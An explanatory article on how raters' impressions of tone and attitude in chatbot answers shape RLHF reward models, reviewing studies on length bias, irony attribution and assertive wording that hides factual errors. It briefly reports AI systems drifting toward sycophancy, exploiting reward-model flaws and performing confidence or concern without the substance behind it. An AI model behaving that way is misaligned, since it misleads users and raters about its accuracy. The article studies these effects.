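# How human raters read intentions and attitudes into AI outputs, and what this does to training

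## How a rater's impression becomes a training signal

An AI chatbot's answer can seem confident, evasive, condescending, flattering or sincerely concerned, and that impression can affect how people rate it. Developers use these ratings to train chatbots, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model to produce more of what people rate highly. A rater's impression of attitude can therefore affect how later models write, even when the impression is mistaken. Research on this subject comes from machine learning, survey research and studies of how readers perceive style.

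Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to work out 15% of 80 without a calculator. One answer is "Take a tenth, which is 8, then add half of that, which is 4, to get 12." The other gives the same steps but opens with "This is really quite simple if you slow down" and closes with "It is important to remember to check your work." Both are correct, but a rater, meaning anyone who scores or compares a model's answers, picks the first.

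The rater may have rejected an answer because it sounded condescending or because it was two sentences longer, or may have been tired and clicked on whichever answer was on the left. In each case, the stored record contains only the prompt, the two answers and a mark showing which one the rater chose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) criticizes feedback-based training in general on these grounds, arguing that choosing one response over another "fails to capture the rationale" behind the preference.

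*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of ratings by study participants. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma", the name of a former president. Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and suggested checking the latest sources. The participant preferred the second answer, probably because it was correct. But it was also longer and more cautious, and the rating doesn't separate those qualities from its accuracy.

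### From a comparison to a reward

RLHF starts with a model that developers have trained on a large body of text and then tuned on example answers. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters compare them. Developers ask for comparisons partly because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as politeness and tone are hard to specify with a single "correct" response. Comparisons are therefore partly meant to capture how raters respond to tone.

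Developers use these comparisons, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number that estimates how much people would like the answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much this training can exploit flaws in the reward model.

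*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so one rater's preference for a certain tone can enter the data dozens of times from a single prompt.

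To turn choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, and neither does a disclaimer that lowers both rewards equally. A reward model can therefore learn how raters judge a disclaimer only from pairs in which the answers differ on it.

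Some invented numbers show how manner can outweigh substance, which is what an answer contributes apart from its manner: accuracy, relevance, completeness and safety. An attributed attitude is the motive or stance a reader takes a text to express, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. Let raters give substance a weight of 0.6 and attributed attitude a weight of 0.4. Answer A is solid but cold, with substance 2 and attitude 0. Answer B is thinner and much warmer, with substance 1 and attitude 3. Then:

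r_A = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

r_B = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

The gap is 0.6 in B's favour, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so B wins roughly 65% of comparisons despite having half A's substance. These raters give a point of substance more weight than a point of attitude, but B's lead in attitude is large enough to outweigh its deficit in substance. Under the same weights, an answer with no substance and an attitude score of 3 would total 1.2 and tie with A.

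The weighted sum is a simplification, but Liu and colleagues describe reward models that compute exactly such a sum over features of the text. None of those features is labeled "attitude". The reward model learns only from wording and choices, so any weight raters give to an attitude becomes weight on the wording that goes with it. Such wording is a cue, such as a hedge, an apology, or the phrase "it is important to remember".

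Training is more complicated in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, weighted differently, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference data. Developers also increasingly use rewards based on results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss the suggestion that human feedback will matter less as a result. They leave the long-run question open, but point out that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

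### Five steps from wording to habit

For a rater's impression to become a habit of the model, it has to pass through a chain:

1. The wording of an answer contains a cue.
2. The rater takes the cue as a sign of some attitude.
3. That attribution changes the rating.
4. The reward model, after many such ratings, scores answers with the cue higher or lower.
5. The trained model produces the cue more often or less often.

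Evidence that one step happens doesn't show that the next one does. A rater can find an answer smug and still give it the top rating for being correct. A reward model can also learn a preference that the language model trained with it doesn't, and Buyl and colleagues found signs of this in a dataset of safety ratings from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They used GPT-4o to judge which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", then worked out from raters' choices which principle took priority when two conflicted. The two reward models they trained on the dataset ordered 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs of principles differently from the human raters. For the language models they then trained with those reward models, the figures were 71.2% and 43.9%, slightly worse than before the training. The researchers asked the language models which of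 two answers was better but did not examine what the models themselves wrote, so the models' behaviour may have changed more than the figures suggest.

Training can also enlarge a preference that was slight in the data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports for longer answers.

### Disliking the words or hearing an attitude

Suppose that, over thousands of comparisons, answers containing "it is important to remember" lose more often than answers without it. This pattern alone would not show that raters think the answer is lecturing them. The disclaimer also makes an answer longer and delays the useful part, and a rater who dislikes it only for its length has not read any intention or attitude into the answer. The phrase may also appear mostly on touchy topics, where the rest of the answer could be worse too.

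Length could also explain raters' preferences, and it is hard to rule out. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to assess quality, the answer that the researchers had built to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Human judges preferred it in 66.9% of cases. The researchers then regenerated answers to reverse which one was longer, and collected 300 judgements from 12 annotators. They still did not treat the result as a clean measure of length bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses PRISM's data, PRISM's designers instructed the models to stay under 50 words, partly to control for length. Answers within that limit can still differ in length, as the two about South Africa do, at two words and 33.

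*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) describes the general difficulty. A writer gives a text some property, such as politeness, along with others that tend to accompany it, and a reader may or may not perceive that property accurately. An analyst who wants to infer the effect of what the writer did from the effect of what readers perceive must assume, among other things, that readers perceive the writer's intent correctly. This assumption is hard to justify for a chatbot, because it is far from clear that a chatbot has any intent. Researchers can still measure the wording and the reader's perception, but they have to measure them separately.

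A single perception can also combine several impressions. *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data* (2022) observes that a reader's sense that an email is polite may consist of impressions of its sentiment and formality, among other things. Isolating the effect of one feature also requires accounting for all the language around it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that a poor representation of the surrounding text can bias the estimate by omitting variables that matter.

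A better test uses a counterfactual pair, which is two answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. To test the disclaimer, researchers could replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the ratings rise, length alone doesn't explain why they were lower with the disclaimer. Raters may have found the disclaimer condescending or merely stale, so researchers would also need to ask them what attitude they perceived and check whether the ratings vary with what they report.

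If raters mark answers down for their length, a developer can fix the problem by shortening them. But if raters are reacting to condescension, short condescending answers will still annoy people, and a reward model that has learned only to favor shorter answers will score them too highly.

The same person can rate the same answer differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In one case, a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" received 87 and 54. The answer could pass for balanced or for evasive, and the researchers think the score depended on which reading came to mind. That is plausible, but they are inferring what the participant was thinking. Scores can also vary widely without the rater reading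 any attitude into the answer. Another participant scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to raters who had no real preference and answered because the task required a number.

### Who does the rating

The instructions given to paid annotators can invite them to judge attitude. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for their final evaluations. Under these instructions, outputs should be kind and respectful, and long or rambling answers count against a model. In borderline cases, annotators consider which output they would rather get from a customer assistant "who is trying to help you with this task", which has them picture a person with a motive. Annotators worked to different priorities when the same project collected its training data, putting helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness.

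These annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered high. They were mostly judging replies to other people's questions, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that an annotator may misjudge what the user wanted. Tone raises a similar problem, since an annotator who hears condescension is guessing how the answer would strike somebody else. Other projects have left more to each annotator's judgment. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what counted as helpful or harmful, according to a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

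Study participants usually rate outputs for research rather than for product development. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 1,500 people from 75 countries earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They wrote their own prompts, so the answers addressed them directly. They also described in their own words what they wanted from an AI system, so researchers can compare those descriptions with their scores.

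Users' votes are the hardest ratings to interpret because users supply so little else. OpenAI has used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of its reward signals. ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce such a screen in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and presume that the choices feed a later reward model. On Arena, a public site that ranks AI models, visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote before the names appear. According to its *FAQ*, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and adds a correction for style. It also shares data with the companies that build the models. Votes on Arena may influence what those companies release, but a leaderboard ranking is not itself a training reward.

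### When the impression is fair

A rater who marks down a condescending answer may be doing the job well, because tone can be part of what makes an answer good. A beginner who is told that percentages are simple for anyone who slows down may not ask the next question, and a patient with a frightening test result needs the facts in a form they can take in. In the example of 15% of 80, both answers gave 12 and were equal in substance, so a rater could choose the plain one for its tone without favoring a less helpful answer.

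Ratings can still be useful evidence of what people want. Despite their criticism, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings work reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it and use an interface that records those views accurately. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions.

The risk is performed attitude, meaning wording that displays an attitude without the conduct that attitude implies. A hedge is useful when the claim is uncertain, and a confident tone is useful when confident answers are more often right. A rater who cannot check the facts can judge only by the tone, and will reward it whether or not it is warranted.

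## Experiments on how readers infer a writer's attitude from text

A rater who finds "It is important to remember to check your work" condescending infers that attitude, since the sentence contains no insult and gives sound advice. Linguists and psychologists have long studied this kind of inference, mostly with human writers. More recently, some of them have given readers identical sentences and told one group that a person wrote them and another that an AI did. Readers who think an AI wrote the sentences still infer intentions from them, but less often.

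### Grice and the assumption of cooperation

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation assume the others are cooperating. They expect each other to say what they believe, say about as much as the occasion needs, stay relevant and try to be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners usually look for something the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. Spotorno and colleagues (2013), in *What's behind a P600*, summarise this tradition as holding that speakers are agents with beliefs and desires, and that interpreting an utterance includes working out the speaker's intention.

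The harmless reminder about checking your work shows how a reader can infer an attitude this way. The learner asked for 15% of 80, and the reminder doesn't help with that. A learner who assumes the tutor is cooperating will look for a reason the tutor added it, and an obvious one is that the tutor thinks the learner is careless. Another learner might decide that the tutor says this to everybody and not feel slighted. The same words can usually express several intentions. Gibbs, in *Intentions in the Experience of Meaning*, gives the example of asking a friend about the latest Woody Allen movie, which could be the start of a discussion or an invitation to go and see it.

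Because listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, they can also miss the speaker's attitude, as when they don't notice that a politician has answered a different question from the one asked.

A learner can reasonably guess that a human tutor who gives this reminder once has formed a view of them. The same guess could easily be wrong about a chatbot, which may add the reminder whoever is asking because raters liked answers with reminders.

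### Tone in e-mail and text messages

Readers often misjudge tone even when a person did intend one, and writers don't expect them to. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Kruger, Epley and colleagues reported five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone without gesture, emphasis or intonation. People tended to overestimate how well they communicated over e-mail. The last two experiments suggested that one cause was egocentrism, the difficulty of stepping outside one's own perspective. A writer who means a line as a joke "hears" it as a joke while rereading it, and so doesn't notice that it can be read seriously.

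Some people who work on chatbots are in the same position as the senders in this finding. Someone who writes example answers for training and adds "just a quick reminder" to be friendly will hear the phrase as friendly.

In the e-mail experiments, a reader who took a message as serious was wrong if the sender had meant it sarcastically. Researchers have no comparable way to check a reader's interpretation of a chatbot's tone, so they have to compare readers with one another, or change one thing about the text or its supposed author and see whether the interpretation changes.

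*Texting insincerely* (Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a full stop changes how sincere a reply seems. Participants read short exchanges in which the reply either did or didn't end with one. They rated replies with the full stop as less sincere when the exchange appeared as text messages, but not when it appeared as handwritten notes. The two versions of a reply are close to a counterfactual pair, since a full stop can't make a reply noticeably longer or less informative.

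Readers didn't judge the handwritten notes more harshly for ending in a full stop, which suggests they don't dislike full stops as such. A likely explanation is that a text message ends when the sender presses send, so the full stop looks optional, and readers look for a reason behind an optional choice. If so, researchers can't assume that a cue means the same thing in every medium. For example, "I'd be happy to help!" could sound warm from a shop assistant but mean nothing at the top of a chatbot's answer, where readers have seen it hundreds of times.

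Laboratory ratings of sincerity may also overstate the effect of punctuation in texts between friends. Celia Klin, one of the researchers, told Binghamton University that a useful next step would be a task closer to actual texting, and that the role of punctuation ought to depend on the topic and the relationship between the texters.

### Social responses to computers

Grice's account concerns speakers who have intentions, but people may treat a machine as a social partner even when they know it is a machine. This finding is associated with the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon. *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, a review of how knowledge about a speaker affects understanding, mentions politeness and gender stereotypes among the social habits people bring to machines.

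*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) summarizes one of the politeness experiments, in which participants worked with a computer and then evaluated its performance. Some gave their evaluation to the same computer, some to a different computer in another room, and some on paper. The first group rated the computer higher, as people do when the person they are evaluating asks them face to face.

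Nass and Moon attribute such behaviour to mindlessness, meaning that people follow social routines without considering whether they suit a machine. A polite rating is therefore poor evidence that the rater thinks the machine has feelings, but it could still distort the data. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons sit in the same window as the answer, much like the first condition of the experiment. If today's users are as polite as those participants were, they will rate answers more favourably there than they would elsewhere.

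### The same words from a poet and a program

Three experiments published in 1991 tested whether a supposed author's intentions change what readers find in a sentence. The researchers showed people metaphorical comparisons ("A family album is like a museum"), literal ones ("An art gallery is like a museum") and nonsensical ones ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). They told some readers that famous twentieth-century poets had written the comparisons, and others that a computer program had put them together at random from a list of words.

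Readers in the first experiment rated both the metaphors and the literal comparisons as more meaningful when they believed poets had written them. In the second, readers had to decide quickly whether each comparison meant anything. They accepted metaphors attributed to poets faster, but also took longer to reject nonsense attributed to poets, perhaps because they tried harder to find meaning in it. In the third, readers wrote more interpretations of the comparisons they believed were by poets.

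Readers therefore search harder for meaning when they think someone meant something. But a program that picks words at random is an extreme comparison, because its output has no point to find. A modern chatbot's text fits the question, and users have good practical reasons to read it as if it had a point. The difference in how hard readers search should be smaller between a person's text and a chatbot's, and more recent experiments have measured it.

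### What an ERP measures

Many of these experiments record event-related potentials (ERPs), which are brain responses timed from the moment a stimulus appears. Electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny voltages while a person reads. The response to a single word is hard to distinguish from other brain activity, so researchers collect responses to many words of one type and compare them with responses to words of another type.

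The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected or doesn't fit the meaning so far. The P600 is a positive swing at around 600 milliseconds, associated with reworking a sentence to repair its grammar or find a nonliteral meaning. It is useful for studying irony because readers have to discard the literal compliment in "You eat so healthily!" when it is addressed to someone who has eaten nothing but fried chicken.

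An event-related potential (ERP) shows when the brain processes two kinds of text differently and roughly how large the difference is, but not what the reader concluded. The review *Neuropragmatics* notes that the effects also vary with the task and the method.

Knowledge about a human speaker can change these responses. In *The communicative style of a speaker can affect language comprehension* (2010), participants read remarks by two speakers, one of whom made 70% of the ironic ones. Ironic remarks from the other, usually literal speaker produced a larger P600 than that speaker's literal remarks did. Readers had learned which speaker tended to be ironic and used this knowledge within a second of seeing a word. Telling readers that the speaker is an AI gives them similar information about the speaker.

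### Irony from a person and from an AI

Rao and colleagues used the fried chicken exchange and 79 others like it. Each had a second version in which the reply was apt if taken literally ("I ate salad all day today"). The participants were native Mandarin speakers with an average age of 23. The researchers told 30 of them that both speakers were human and 29 that the replies came from an AI companion, but the words were the same for both groups.

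After the ERP recording, participants went through the exchanges again. When they judged that a reply didn't literally fit, they attributed it to irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else. Each participant had seen 40 replies meant to be ironic, so dividing the counts by 40 gives approximate shares.

| How participants explained the reply | Replies said to be a person's | Replies said to be an AI's |
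|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

The differences for irony and misunderstanding were statistically significant, and the difference for politeness narrowly missed significance. Irony was still the most common explanation in both groups. Participants who called a reply ironic then said whether it was sarcastic or humorous, and the label had no detectable effect on their answers. Readers who thought the AI was being ironic seem to have judged its motive much as they would a person's.

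This last result matters most for a rater's impression of attitude. Raters know that an AI wrote the answers they rate, so they are in the position of the second group. They might be more likely than readers of human prose to attribute an odd sentence to error. But a rater who does perceive a dig in an answer may interpret it the same way as if a person had written it.

Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a "partial intentional stance" toward AI. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs and aims. The brain responses at first seem to fit this conclusion. The difference in P600 between ironic and literal replies was 0.62 microvolts for the supposed human and 0.35 for the supposed AI. The researchers interpret the smaller difference as a sign that readers put less effort into recovering an intended meaning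 from the AI's replies.

But the P600 results are hard to interpret. Within the AI group, participants who considered AI more sincere or more trustworthy had smaller P600 differences. Rao and colleagues take this to mean that trust made the irony easier to process. They therefore treat a small P600 as a sign of withheld intention when they compare the two groups, but as a sign of easy understanding when they compare people within the AI group. Both could be true, but we can't tell from the P600 alone which is at work. Rao and colleagues had also found in earlier work that grammatical errors produce a larger P600 when readers attribute them to an AI, probably because people expect AI to get grammar right. The choices participants made when asked are better evidence than the P600.

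Even the choice of "misunderstanding" is ambiguous. It was supposed to mean that the reader saw no deliberate message, but someone who thinks the AI misheard "fried chicken" as "salad" may also think it was sincerely paying a compliment. That reader thinks the AI is less competent but may still treat it as a speaker. Rao and colleagues also suggest that the scripted replies may have sounded slightly unnatural, and that participants were willing to call this a mistake in an AI but too polite to do so with a person.

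Rao and colleagues cite an experiment from before large language models that had a different result. People rated a computer's irony as about as ironic and as intentional as a person's. Rao and colleagues suggest that people respond to simple machines out of automatic social habit, but deliberately consider whether today's more capable machines have a mind. The two experiments also differed in language, design and type of irony, which could also explain the different results.

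### Where the label makes little difference

The AI label doesn't lower every judgement. In a second experiment, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *A funny companion*, told 57 people that Mandarin puns came from either an AI or a human partner. On a five-point scale, participants rated jokes 1.94 points above ordinary control sentences when the partner was supposedly an AI and 1.63 points above them when it was supposedly human. The difference between the two partners was not statistically significant. Participants' brain responses differed much more. The N400 difference between jokes and controls was 0.26 microvolts for the AI and 1.31 for the human, and a later response linked to emotion and evaluation was larger for the AI.

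Rao and colleagues think people expected little of an AI comedian and were then pleasantly surprised. Brain responses differed between the AI and human sources, but funniness ratings did not. A reward model trained on such ratings can't reflect a difference in processing that doesn't affect them. By contrast, people rate an empathic reply lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*, also found that labelling sentences as coming from a human or an AI did not change readers' judgements. Twenty-nine people read Spanish sentences, each preceded by an icon showing the source. They judged whether factual statements, such as one about the colour of a dog's tongue, were true, and whether they agreed with moral statements. The icon affected brain responses at the start of the sentence, before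 the word that made the statement true or false. False statements then produced much the same N400 brain response with either icon.

Readers can check the claim that a dog's tongue is pink against what they know, without asking why anyone wrote it, but to recognise irony they have to consider the writer's intention. The label may therefore matter most when the reading depends on a motive, as it does when raters judge attitude rather than facts. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. For example, Filimonova and colleagues switched the source from sentence to sentence, while Rao and colleagues kept it the same for each person.

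### Speaking as if a machine had motives

When people say that a car doesn't want to start, nobody concludes that they think it has desires. A rater who writes "this answer is smug" may likewise mean only that it reads like something a smug person would write. On this view, experiments on intentional language show which words people find convenient, but very little about what they think is happening inside the machine. Results on politeness toward computers give this view some support. Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* that users treat computers as social partners even while saying that social norms shouldn't apply to them.

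A comment box or a "how sincere is this?" scale can't show whether readers believe the writer has the attitude they describe, because those who believe it and those who don't would give the same answers. Changing how the writer is labeled while keeping the words fixed is more informative. Readers applied "ironic" at different rates to two sets of identical replies with different labels, so they weren't using it only to describe the wording. But the label also changes how competent readers expect the writer to be, so this test needs a second measure.

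Peters and colleagues told 40 participants that feedback on them came from another person, from ChatGPT, or from AICA-2, described as an AI with conscious processing. All the feedback was actually random. After each block, participants rated how conscious the sender was. They rated the person far above both AIs, and AICA-2 slightly above ChatGPT. The supposed sender had no detectable effect on how pleasant or unpleasant they found the feedback. However, they found feedback attributed to the person more arousing, and it produced a larger late brain response than feedback attributed to either AI.

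Praise from something that people considered barely conscious was about as pleasant as praise from a person. This suggests that people can react to a message's apparent attitude without much belief in a mind behind it. An early brain response was somewhat related to belief, since it differed more between the two AIs in participants who saw a bigger difference in consciousness between them (a correlation of −0.43). However, this analysis was exploratory, the sample was small, and the later brain response showed no such relationship.

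A better test would combine the methods by varying the label on identical answers, offering "it didn't mean anything by it" as a reply, and asking the same people whether they think the system has intentions. If the label affected only those who say yes, their talk of motives would reflect a belief that the system has them. An equal effect on everyone would more likely come from expectations about competence or from habit.

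It is also possible that raters do have a person in mind. Rao and colleagues suggest that people who attributed intentions to early computers may have been treating the machine as an extension of its programmer. Similarly, a rater who resents a lecture from a chatbot may resent the company behind it, believing, perhaps correctly, that the company wanted it to lecture.

Raters who attribute a motive to an AI system may believe it has one or may be using a figure of speech. The figure of speech can affect training as much as the belief, because the rater clicks the same option either way. Belief matters more for predicting whether the reaction will last. A reaction based on belief in a motive may fade as people learn how such systems work, while a dislike of the phrasing would not necessarily fade.

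### From one sentence to a long answer

Chatbot answers are much longer than the texts in most of these experiments, but Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026) used whole stories in *Who Wrote the Story*. They had 38 Czech speakers read two fairy-tale-like narratives and told them that an AI had written one and a person the other, although people had written both. A quarter of the 130 sentences ended in a word that made no sense. These words produced a smaller N400 in the supposed AI story, so belief about the author can affect how people read texts much longer than a single sentence. But the N400 is a response to single words and doesn't show whether readers found the narrator kind or superior.

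Readers' impressions of a writer's attitude may build up differently over several paragraphs. One "it is important to remember" is easy to overlook, but a third may make all of them read as a lecture. If the answer solves the problem in its first line, though, readers may feel enough goodwill not to mind the third. An experiment with one reply and one critical word can't show either effect.

The laboratory task also differs from paid annotation. In the irony experiment, words appeared one at a time for 700 milliseconds each, and the later questions drew attention to the exact point where the reply went wrong. A paid annotator comparing two long answers can skim, and also has to think about accuracy and completeness. Annotators will miss some cues that are obvious in the laboratory, and will notice others but give more weight to other qualities of the answer. The short experiments are therefore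 a better guide to what readers can infer than to how much those inferences affect a rating.

The participants in the irony experiment were also reading other people's conversations, so they were more like annotators judging replies to strangers' prompts than users reading advice about their own lives. Someone who had just admitted to eating fried chicken all day might take "You eat so healthily!" more personally than an onlooker would.

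## Confident wording and judged accuracy

"The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" and "I think it might be Ngerulmud" give the same answer, but a reader who has never heard of the place will probably trust the first sentence more. The sentences differ in assertiveness, which is how confident the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right. People who rate chatbot answers also seem to overlook mistakes in confidently worded answers.

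### Asking models to sound sure or unsure

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. For others, the hidden instruction was to use simple language, as if for a child, or complex language, like an expert's.

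The researchers collected 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks, from paid annotators who couldn't see the hidden instructions. One group scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. Telling a model to sound knowledgeable might also change how often it is right, so the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error.

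| Hidden instruction | Answers where annotators marked a factual error | Answers where the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the annotators marked was real, they missed over 40% of the errors in cautious answers and about 90% of those in assertive ones. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also marked the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The same happened with answers that misrepresented the user's request. Annotators marked this error in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

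### How far the experiment isolates tone

The researchers chose which instruction each answer got, so the pattern can't arise merely because models sound more confident on questions they find easy. But the instructions changed more than the tone. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The assertive version gave a recipe. These answers are far from a counterfactual pair, which would differ only in tone.

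Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals of reasonable requests rose from 3.5% with no style instruction to 24% with the cautious one. The researchers left refusals out of the figures in the table, so if the models mostly refused requests they would have handled badly, the remaining cautious answers would be unusually accurate.

All this may explain why the researchers found the fewest errors in cautious answers, but not why the annotators marked the most errors in them. If the annotators had been responding only to the content, they should have marked fewer errors in the cautious answers, which were shorter and more accurate.

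The percentages come from small counts. If the researchers split the answers evenly among the instructions, the annotators marked factual errors in about 16 cautious answers and 7 assertive ones. The researchers' percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The argument would hold even if assertive answers were as accurate as cautious ones, or slightly more so. If they were much more accurate, the annotators would have been right to mark fewer errors in them.

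It also depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as an error. They wrote the instructions, expected assertiveness to mislead people, and could presumably see the tone of the answers they were checking, so they may have checked confident answers more closely. They acknowledge that their annotations are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". A stronger check would have somebody else rewrite each factual claim in neutral wording and give the list to fact-checkers who know nothing about the experiment.

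I still expect the main result to hold after such a check. The annotators' error counts don't depend on the researchers' judgement, and annotators marked fewer errors in answers that sounded more assertive, whether or not a hidden instruction had produced the tone.

### Style as a sign of knowledge

Hosking and colleagues explain the result through "language ideology", a term from the study of language and society for the way people judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness by style. Much of the research concerns speech. Listeners, for example, consider non-native speakers less credible. Applied to chatbots, the idea is that a confident statement sounds true, and that long words suggest an intelligent author who probably has the facts right.

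The experiment supports only half of this. Annotators marked factual errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones, which is not a significant difference. If they were using style in general as a sign of intelligence, complex language should also have led them to mark fewer errors.

Grice's idea that readers assume a writer is cooperating could also explain the effect of assertiveness. A reader who assumes this will take "I'm not sure" as information about the answer and look at it more closely. On this account, the annotators read the cautious answers sensibly but mistakenly took a confident tone as equally informative.

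Or the tone may have affected annotators' overall opinion of the answer, which then affected everything else they marked. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that models had written for a different prompt. Annotators marked these down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that annotators form a first impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

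A separate group rated assertiveness, so the people who marked errors never reported what attitude they perceived. We therefore don't know whether the annotators who missed an error thought the chatbot was knowledgeable. We do know that readers could notice the difference in tone, and that tone or something that came with it changed the error marks.

### Assertiveness and quality scores

Answers that one group of raters found more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores from another group. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since annotators might score an answer highly because it sounds sure, or people might find an answer assertive because it is good.

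The wording of the rating question makes the second possibility more likely. Annotators rated "how assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive. An answer that avoids the question it was asked will also score low on both scales, whatever its tone. The correlation is therefore much weaker evidence than the error marks.

The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They take this as evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but call it preliminary because the two models differ in other ways too. The comparison shows that an answer can score well without sounding especially confident.

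### Disliking doubt more than liking certainty

Users who vote on chatbot answers also seem to dislike expressions of doubt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers on 29 properties, such as "friendly", "authoritative" and "admits limits". For each property, they estimated the chance that an answer wins if it does better on that property and the others are held equal, so 50% means that the property makes no difference to the vote.

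Admitting limits was among the three properties users liked least in all nine groups of prompts that Li and colleagues highlight, including requests for advice, creative writing and unsafe requests. Users also cared surprisingly little about mistakes. An answer had a 62.9% chance of winning if it had fewer severe errors, 52.5% if it had fewer moderate ones and 49.0% if it had fewer minor ones. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 76.2% chance of winning.

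These are correlations, and an answer that admits a limit often fails to do what the user asked. A user who asks for a poem and gets an explanation of why the model can't write one has good reason to vote for the other answer. When the user's intent was unclear, answers that tried to clarify it were among the most popular. So users may object less to a model's uncertainty than to getting no useful answer.

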